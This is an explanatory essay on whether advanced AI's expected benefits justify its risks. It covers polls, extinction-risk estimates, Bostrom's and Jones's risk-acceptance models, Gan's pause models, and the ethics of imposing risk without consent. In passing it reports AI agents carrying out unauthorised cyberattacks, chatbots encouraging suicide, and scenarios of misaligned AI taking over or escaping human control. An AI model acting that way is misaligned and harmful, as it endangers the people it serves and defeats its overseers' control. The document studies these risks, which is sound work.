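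### Deaths and other people's convenience

Some people reject this kind of sum altogether, because it lets enough small conveniences outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers are watching, so adding up the viewers' enjoyment seems to be a mistake.

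The usual reply is that societies already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and few people want to ban cars. The $13 million in the table reflects choices of this kind. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is a price for a small risk spread over many people, and it does not imply that any of them would sell their life for that amount.

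Scanlon's example is still a problem for chatbot developers, because viewers cannot watch the match unless Jones stays where he is, but users can have nearly all of a chatbot's benefits without its most dangerous replies. In about two months, OpenAI greatly improved ChatGPT's performance on OpenAI's own tests of conversations about suicide. If a developer could have prevented a death that easily, other users' convenience does not excuse the death, because they could have had that convenience anyway. So if chatbots do more good than harm, that can justify having them without justifying the way a company built one.

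The deaths that AI causes despite reasonable precautions are weighed partly against the lives it saves. A chatbot that discourages one user from getting help may persuade another to go to hospital. People who think convenience can't justify deaths can still accept some deaths in order to save other lives, though many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

### What the public, AI researchers and risk experts think

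Americans lean towards a negative view of AI, but by how much depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac University (2026) offered no middle option when it asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative.

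| Survey of American adults | More good or positive | More harm or negative | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 34% | 55% | Not offered |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 16% | 40% | 31% |

Opinion of AI has worsened in the surveys that repeat the same question. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. In Gallup's polls, it fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, Gallup's figure rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

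Many of the same people say chatbots help them personally. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used chatbots, and 30% of all adults said using them helped their productivity, while 5% said it hurt. One would expect this if users gain and other people are harmed, or if people judge their own lives from experience and society from the news. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations, and its questions about society concern the future, so it is weak evidence about the balance today.

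AI researchers are more hopeful than the British public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% expected AI to bring more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*. The two groups agreed much more closely about particular dangers. For example, 77% of researchers and 68% of the public thought AI made misinformation worse. Researchers know more about what the technology can do, but they also chose to work on it, and they are unlikely to be the people whose jobs or photographs are at stake.

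The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues in late 2025 rated only harms, so their answers don't show whether AI's benefits outweigh them. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. At $13 million a life, a million deaths would cost $13 trillion. A 10% chance could therefore represent an expected loss of $10 billion or $1.3 trillion, depending on which outcome the expert had in mind. The first figure is small compared with the consumer surplus, while the second is several times larger than it.

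### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Some critics think experts should spend less time on such catastrophes. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that extinction makes such good headlines that it draws attention away from discrimination and other harms AI is already causing. They also see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the public debate about ethics, because the executives profit from AI and may neglect the concerns of poorer countries. They want people to consider extinction alongside present harms and other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

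Carlini quotes a sharper version of this point from Bender and Hanna, who write that "we don't need to construct a thought experiment like the paper-clip maximizer" to recognise conditions that no human should have to endure. The paper-clip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because someone told it to make them. Carlini agrees but still wants people to work on both problems, as in his comparison with the coal plant.

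In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. They showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which were their greater concern throughout. Extinction does not dominate AI researchers' thinking either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, one of O'Donovan's co-authors, concludes from their survey that researchers on the whole are not concerned about it.

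These results do not fully answer Jecker and colleagues, because it is easier to worry about two problems than to act on both. A foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing machines from escaping human control cannot spend that money on helping the victims of faked images, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. Some measures serve both purposes, however. Independent testing before release could catch a model that encourages suicide as well as one that helps to make a virus. Most of the papers Carlini counted at the Montreal conference dealt with neither kind of harm, so the field could put more researchers on either without taking any from the other.

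## Weighing a chance of catastrophe against the expected gains

Developers who build more capable AI systems hope for gains such as cures for most diseases, and they accept some chance of a disaster. Both the gains and the disaster would be far larger than anything chatbots have caused. People disagree about how large the chance of disaster is, and just as much about how large a chance would be acceptable.

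### Estimates of the risk

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites two groups that forecast AI's development, Samotsvety Forecasting and the AI Futures Project. Dario Amodei gave a range in a 2023 podcast interview. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in 2026 while judging current models low-risk. The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity.

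| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Below 0.01% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% |
| Tournament AI specialists | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (survey medians) | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | Varies | 5–10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
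| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI's dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Samotsvety Forecasting | Misaligned AI takes over | By 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | People irreversibly lose control of AI | 18 months of full-speed progress | 75% |

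These figures describe different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, enough to count as a catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' sense, so an expert could consistently give 21.5% to such a catastrophe and 1% to extinction. The 75% comes from a worked example that starts when AI can already do all of a software engineer's work, and in which nobody slows down.

Each number is a measure of how strongly someone believes something. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on about a tenth of such days. We can't check a forecast of extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive it. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95% confidence interval for the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change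 with a different panel of experts, so the true risk could lie well outside it.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, one group of researchers estimated the chance of extinction from AI in general, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated only the chance of extinction from people failing to control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. In 2026 AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised. These attacks make loss of control harder to dismiss, but we can't infer from them how often it would end in catastrophe.

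Even a rough estimate can guide a decision. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and would accept no more than 1% has a reason to stop, even if the estimate is several times too high. We also need to know how much risk would be acceptable.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to existential risk, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people alive today could reasonably accept a great deal of it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

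His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1 / 0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

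(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still lengthen the average life. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40 / 60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years now, the limit would rise to 1 − 40 / 120, or about 67%.

The rule allows a high risk of catastrophe even if a cure for ageing is unlikely. Suppose a safely launched superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of providing the cure, and people otherwise still had 40 years to live. The average remaining life after a safe launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77%.

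The rule depends much more on treating every extra year as equally valuable. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In later versions he therefore gives additional years less weight, using a curve from health economics. Applying that curve to the calculation above lowers the limit only to about 93%. But researchers estimated such curves from choices about ordinary lifespans, so the curves are weak evidence about how anyone would value living to 1,000.

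### Waiting for safer systems

The 97% limit would be a bad guide for anyone who could wait and launch later. Bostrom's timing model includes that option. In the model, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people who die during the delay miss the benefits.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p be the current risk of launching and r the rate at which research reduces it. A short extra wait lowers the risk at a rate of r × p, and each person would gain 1/m₁ years from success. People also live through the wait itself, at a rate of one year per year. Against this, people die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years. The gain and the loss are equal when

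rp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁,

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best policy in the model is to wait until the risk falls to this level and then launch. The table gives the resulting delays for several starting risks.

| Starting risk | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
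| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |
| Risk at which to stop waiting | 69% | 32% | 10% | 3% |

In the model, an early launch is best if research reduces the risk very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. The longest delays occur when progress is between these extremes. Even when research cuts the risk by a fifth every year, developers in the model launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is an expected 800 million deaths.

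The constant death rate biases the model towards haste. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but real deaths come mostly at the end of life. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the population. In the model, 22% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay and miss their chance at a longer life. The real figure would be nearer 8%. If research cuts the risk by 20% a year, using the actual death rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 10% to about 3%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay then rises from about three years to about eight.

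In a more complex version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, which let developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests help only if developers are willing to delay after a failure.

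Old and ill people have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, since they are the least likely to survive a long wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best delay. His reasoning also implies that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would lengthen the best delay. If people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait as long as fifty years before launching.

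### Jones's stopping rule

The economist Charles Jones begins with wealth rather than lifespan. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Running the AI for T years raises each person's consumption from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. If the extinction risk is δ a year, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, expected wellbeing is proportional to

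e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) through growth and subtracts δ × u(c) through the added risk. The society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so the left side is currently about 6. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption, while the risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption. Continuing with AI is worthwhile until the value of a year of life reaches 10 / 1 = 10 years of consumption.

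How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), so

6 + ln(c/c₀) = 10,

c/c₀ = e⁴ ≈ 55,

T = 4 / 0.10 = 40 years,

and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one third. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster. They measure the speed with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

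| How fast extra money loses value | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times the present | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times the present | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times the present | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should not run the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones's two risk figures are illustrative, but they are close to some real estimates. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, so someone who accepts Hubinger's figure as a minimum cannot tell from this rule whether to continue or stop.

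Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a one-off risk of only about 7%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) similarly conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, with realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the danger of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if the danger could not be eliminated.

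If AI also halved the death rate, the risk that Jones finds acceptable when γ is 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra money soon matters little to people, but in these models a longer life directly offsets a risk of dying. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on superintelligence greatly extending life, and on nothing safer being able to do the same within a few decades.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

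Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count morally. On the impersonal view, the loss of possible future people counts too. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the difference with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, or 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once estimated conservatively that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they count as well, the expected loss is 10 billion lives.

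The impersonal view also changes how long to wait. Individual deaths during a delay still matter, but they are a tiny loss beside the whole future, which ends only if humanity does. The main cost of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. If h is the yearly chance of that, humanity's prospects are best when

rp = h(1 − p),

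p = h / (h + r).

Bostrom attributes essentially this rule to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. For illustration, if h is 0.1% a year and research cuts the risk from AI by 20% a year, developers should wait until the risk is about 0.4%, compared with 10% in the model that counts only living people. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is 17 years instead of three. Someone who takes the impersonal view has to accept that about a billion people would die in that time, many of whom superintelligence might have saved.

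The impersonal view does not always favour caution. When Jones gives the distant future nearly full weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but exceeds 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation lives longer too. However, in this model society must adopt AI at once or never. If it could get the same longer lives thirty years later at a much lower risk, waiting would be better, because it would lose only thirty years of the benefit.

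Defenders of the person-affecting view say that failing to create someone harms nobody, because nobody misses out. But on a strict version of that view, it would also be fine for everyone alive to accept a slightly happier life on condition that no more children were ever born, and most people would surely object to that. A person can think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths without giving every possible future person as much weight as people alive today. Giving future people even a small weight would make the best launch date later.

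### Häggström's objections to Bostrom

Häggström prefers to leave the interests of future people out of his argument, since he thinks AI may kill everyone now alive by 2030. His objections to Bostrom are mostly about what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that many of them, himself included, care about what happens to later generations and about other things besides the length and quality of their own lives. A calculation that counts only the length and quality of living people's lives leaves out some of what those people want, even if unborn people don't count.

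Bostrom suggests that concern for other people roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry for the sake of their grandparents. This covers only concern between people who are already alive, and leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the calculation. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Someone with 40 years left who would accept a risk of at most 10% values the longer life at 40 / 0.9, or about 44 ordinary years. If they would accept at most 1%, the figure is 40.4 years. People who refuse may not have taken the prospect seriously, or they may care more about humanity's survival than their own. Häggström thinks it would be paternalistic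 to override them on the assumption that they are confused, and he complains that the paper never mentions consent.

His remaining objection is that Bostrom can disown the conclusion whenever someone attacks it, by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has told other critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a sound view, and that philosophers should be free to study the parts separately. He also argues that governments already do much more for living citizens than for people in the distant future.

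That is a fair defence of the research, and the paper says plainly that it leaves the impersonal view for later and does not by itself support any policy. But its most memorable lines omit these limits. The paper states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, even though a surgical patient chooses the operation and, if they die, leaves behind a family and a society. A policymaker who remembers only the 97% figure will overestimate how much it settles.

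### The Faust parameter

Some people choose a limit without calculating it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for continued AI development their "Faust parameter", and he puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this risk because AI might save us from the many other things that threaten humanity. His limit is close to Jones's result when γ is 3. It is also below most of the estimates in the first table, so anyone who accepts both this limit and the typical AI researcher's estimate has a reason to want development stopped.

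Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries its own 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Several companies each releasing a few models a year could reach 35 releases in under three years. For the total risk across those releases to stay at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only 1 − 0.98^(1/35), or about one in 1,700.

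This arithmetic holds only if each release brings a new danger. If all the danger came from a single flaw that every model shared, surviving the first release would be good evidence that later releases were safe, and the total risk could stay near 2%. Developers cannot rely on this, because a new model can do things its predecessors could not.

Monthly limits have the same problem. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors would hold each company to a maximum existential risk, for example 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The actual risk would be lower if they usually stayed well below the limit, but the rule would still permit 42%. A limit on the total would be safer, though regulators would have to divide it among companies that all want a larger share.

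### When a pause lowers the risk

A pause in AI development can make a catastrophe either less or more likely. Gan's model includes two risks. Running an AI system of a given ability carries a risk that builds up for as long as the system operates, and training a stronger system carries another because nobody yet knows its properties. A pause stops the second risk while the first keeps building, so it helps only if safety research achieves enough in the meantime.

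For a short pause followed by the same development path, the danger avoided per month is

mA − w.

Here m is the rate at which research reduces all later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 18 months of full-speed progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, so A starts at −ln(0.25), or about 1.386. Research at its usual level removes 8.3% of later danger each month, which makes m about 0.086, and the first model is fairly safe, with w at about 0.002. The danger avoided is therefore

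0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117 per month.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This result depends on m, the amount of danger that a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the value of m to reproduce the 40% that the AI Futures Project expected from regulation, so the result is not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

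In this scenario, a pause raises the risk if it begins after month 15.9. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little of the total danger remains for new research to reduce. Starting from a lower overall risk does not change that date, because A and w shrink together, but it does make the pause less valuable. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% instead of 75%, the same early pause would lower it to about 4%.

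Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that limiting the computing power available for making models more capable would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model would operate for longer. An early pause could still help a little, because companies would keep adding computing power during the pause and then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that rapid progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress. If it is more dangerous, the rush after a pause could make things worse, which is one way Bostrom says a pause could backfire.

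Bostrom wants the pause to come late, when researchers have the finished system to study. Gan's results partly support this. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned earlier no longer applies, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. But pausing then instead of immediately lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, and waiting too long makes the pause harmful. Their results differ because the main harm from waiting in Bostrom's model is ordinary deaths, whereas Gan also counts the danger from the system that researchers are studying. A late pause is therefore a good plan only if developers can keep that system contained.

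The chance of catastrophe also depends on whether competitors pause. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 24-month pause that all sides respect leaves a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. If only the leader pauses, its rival catches up after 12 months, and the chance is 29%.

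## Whether developers may impose the risk without consent

Häggström imagines a taxi carrying you and two close relatives towards a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

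The taxi is a poor test of consent, because the jump would be foolish even if the passengers agreed to it. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of nearly five months of life to save five minutes. Suppose instead that the passengers are asleep and ill, and will each live ten years longer if they reach hospital in time. The driver could easily wake them but jumps without asking, and lands safely. Everyone is better off, yet many people would still think the driver had wronged the passengers by making a choice that was theirs.

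The argument against AI developers relies on that judgement:

1. Exposing people to a serious chance of death without their consent wrongs them unless there is a special justification, even if the expected result is good and no harm follows.
2. Developers who keep building more capable AI expose everyone to a serious chance of death.
3. Almost nobody has consented.
4. Developers have no special justification.
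5. They therefore wrong almost everyone.

Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is negligible, would reject the second premise. Dario Amodei can't easily reject it, since he estimates the risk at 10–25%. The third premise is hard to deny, so most of the philosophical dispute is about the first and fourth.

In support of the first, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) gives the examples of drunk driving and encouraging a small child to play on a cliff. Both seem wrong even when no one is hurt. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who observes that even someone who fires a gun at your head is not certain to hurt you, because the gun could misfire. All harmful acts are risks of some size at the moment of choice, so a developer cannot excuse a risk merely by saying that risking harm is different from doing it. We also need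 to know how large the risk was and what it was for.

### Why people cannot veto every risk

A strict right against all risk would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. One could limit the right to risks above some probability, but the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who believe in strict rights have no principled way to choose that threshold, because they set no minimum for harm either. They think that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights.

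Regulators set a limit for negligible risk anyway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the most common proposals treat a risk of death as negligible below one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that hardly anyone proposes a limit above one in 10,000. Superforecasters estimate a 0.4% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which is 40 times the one-in-10,000 limit. Exceeding a limit means only that a risk needs to be justified, and nearly every published estimate for AI is well above these limits.

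Requiring everyone's agreement does not work either. Hansson notes that you could then stop your neighbours from driving, and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree to superintelligence would amount to banning it. The first premise is therefore defensible only with its exception for special justifications, and the argument depends on what those are.

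### Hansson's fair-exchange condition

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose you to risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. Requiring only that the total benefit exceed the total risk would be too weak, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. Requiring that each risk benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's driving puts you at risk without benefiting you. But you both gain from a rule that lets each of you drive. People also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while someone else breathes the fumes from a factory that makes things you buy.

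Such a system could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a requirement of fairness, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The table compares AI with driving and surgery on four facts that help show whether a risk meets this condition. Bostrom considers surgery the right comparison for AI.

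| | Surgery | Driving | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The patient | Nearly everyone | Investors and staff first, and perhaps everyone later |
| Who bears the loss? | The patient | Anyone near a road | Everyone |
| Can a person opt out? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can anyone compensate for the loss? | Partly | Partly, through insurance | Not after extinction |

AI development as companies now practise it does not meet Hansson's condition. A farmer in Malawi does not expose OpenAI's staff to any comparable danger, and has no guarantee of receiving any cure that a superintelligence discovers. Supporters can reply that vaccines and mobile phones eventually reached most poor countries. It is reasonable to hope that AI's benefits will too, but the farmer has no way to make anyone deliver them. Developers could come closer to meeting the condition by binding themselves to share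 the gains, but they would also have to reduce the risk until the arrangement was good for the farmer.

Developers also could not afford to pay people in advance for accepting the risk. At the $13 million per expected death used earlier, a 1% risk of death would cost $130,000 for each American, or about $44 trillion for 340 million people, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. The true figure is probably higher, because people tend to demand disproportionately more for accepting larger risks.

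### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists such as Scanlon hold that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person separately. They disagree about whether to consider people's prospects before the outcome is known or what actually happens to them. Johann Frick, who favours looking at prospects, uses the example of a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's prospects are

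first vaccine: 8,

second vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Frick chooses the second vaccine because, when the doctors have to decide, it is in every child's interest. But about a thousand children will then die, and each loses far more than a child with a paralysed leg does, so someone who judges by outcomes chooses the first.

Rüger tests Frick's view with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot the one in ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose thick glass will crack and permanently disfigure the people inside, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both approaches tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are

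killing one: (25 × 10) / 26 ≈ 9.62,

disfiguring 25: (10 + 25 × 9.5) / 26 ≈ 9.52,

so Frick's approach tells you to let one hostage die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference, and this is a strong objection. It matters most for disasters such as an engineered pandemic, in which some people die and the rest keep the benefits. If AI killed everyone, the victims would be no mystery.

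People's prospects would still differ with age. Suppose a successful AI launch adds 20 years to everyone's life, launching now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years cuts that risk to 2%. Without a launch, a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has eight.

| Expected years left | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 60 | 8 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.9 × 28 = 25.2 |
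| Launch in ten years | 10 + 0.98 × 70 = 78.6 | 8 |

No choice is best for both people. Frick would then minimise the strongest individual complaint. The younger person loses 6.6 years from launching now rather than waiting, while the older person loses 17.2 years if the developers wait. The older person's complaint is stronger, so by this rule the developers should launch. If the present risk were above about 20%, the younger person's complaint would be stronger and the developers should wait.

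Frick's approach can therefore permit a large risk that nobody has agreed to. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a general dilemma for contractualists. If they judge by outcomes, they struggle to justify the risks of most public policy, and if they judge by prospects, they may end up doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Judging by outcomes does not clearly forbid AI either, because someone who dies of old age while AI is delayed also loses everything.

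Both approaches may leave out the difference between losing years you would have had and missing out on extra ones. Knutsson thinks it is especially bad to risk great harm to others for a "pure benefit", one that doesn't prevent anything bad. You may drive a little faster to get an injured person to hospital, but not to give a passenger more pleasure. By this standard, curing cancer is a much better reason to build AI than making comfortable people richer.

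### Substitutes for asking everyone

Nobody can get the consent of eight billion people, so defenders of AI development might appeal to what people would agree to. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He offers no survey to support this, and the answer surely depends on the size of the risk. Philosophers have tried to avoid such guesses by asking what rational people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Hansson replies that rational people follow different rules about risk. Some try to maximise the average result, while others try to make the worst result as good as possible, and nobody has shown that they would agree.

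An actual vote seems better. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. AI had become a more prominent issue by the American midterms of November 2026, partly because of disputes over data centres. But Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that few people thought either major party would handle AI better. Voters can't give or withhold consent if no candidate offers them the choice, and Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

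Societies usually use regulation to handle risks that individuals cannot refuse. Few people personally approve aircraft safety rules, but voters can remove the government that sets them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it could threaten the right to life. But a regulator can consent on the public's behalf only if it has the power to refuse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 68% of Americans surveyed said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that a majority of Republicans gave that answer even in the spring, when the overall figure was 65%.

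Voters could decide the question directly in a referendum, but one country's vote would still bind people in all the others. Häggström asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This would expose a minority to a risk they had voted against, just as most democratic decisions bind people who opposed them. But majority consent would give developers a far better claim to authority than a decision by a company's board.

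### Polls on building superintelligence

Polls are the nearest thing to a referendum so far, and nearly all the detailed ones are American. The most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, which described "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents were told that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and they rated both before choosing how companies should proceed. The same firm polled 1,000 registered voters a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that this poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely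 voters to agree or disagree with statements.

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026, in Mousicos | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A statement that companies should not yet build smarter-than-human AI | 82% agreed |
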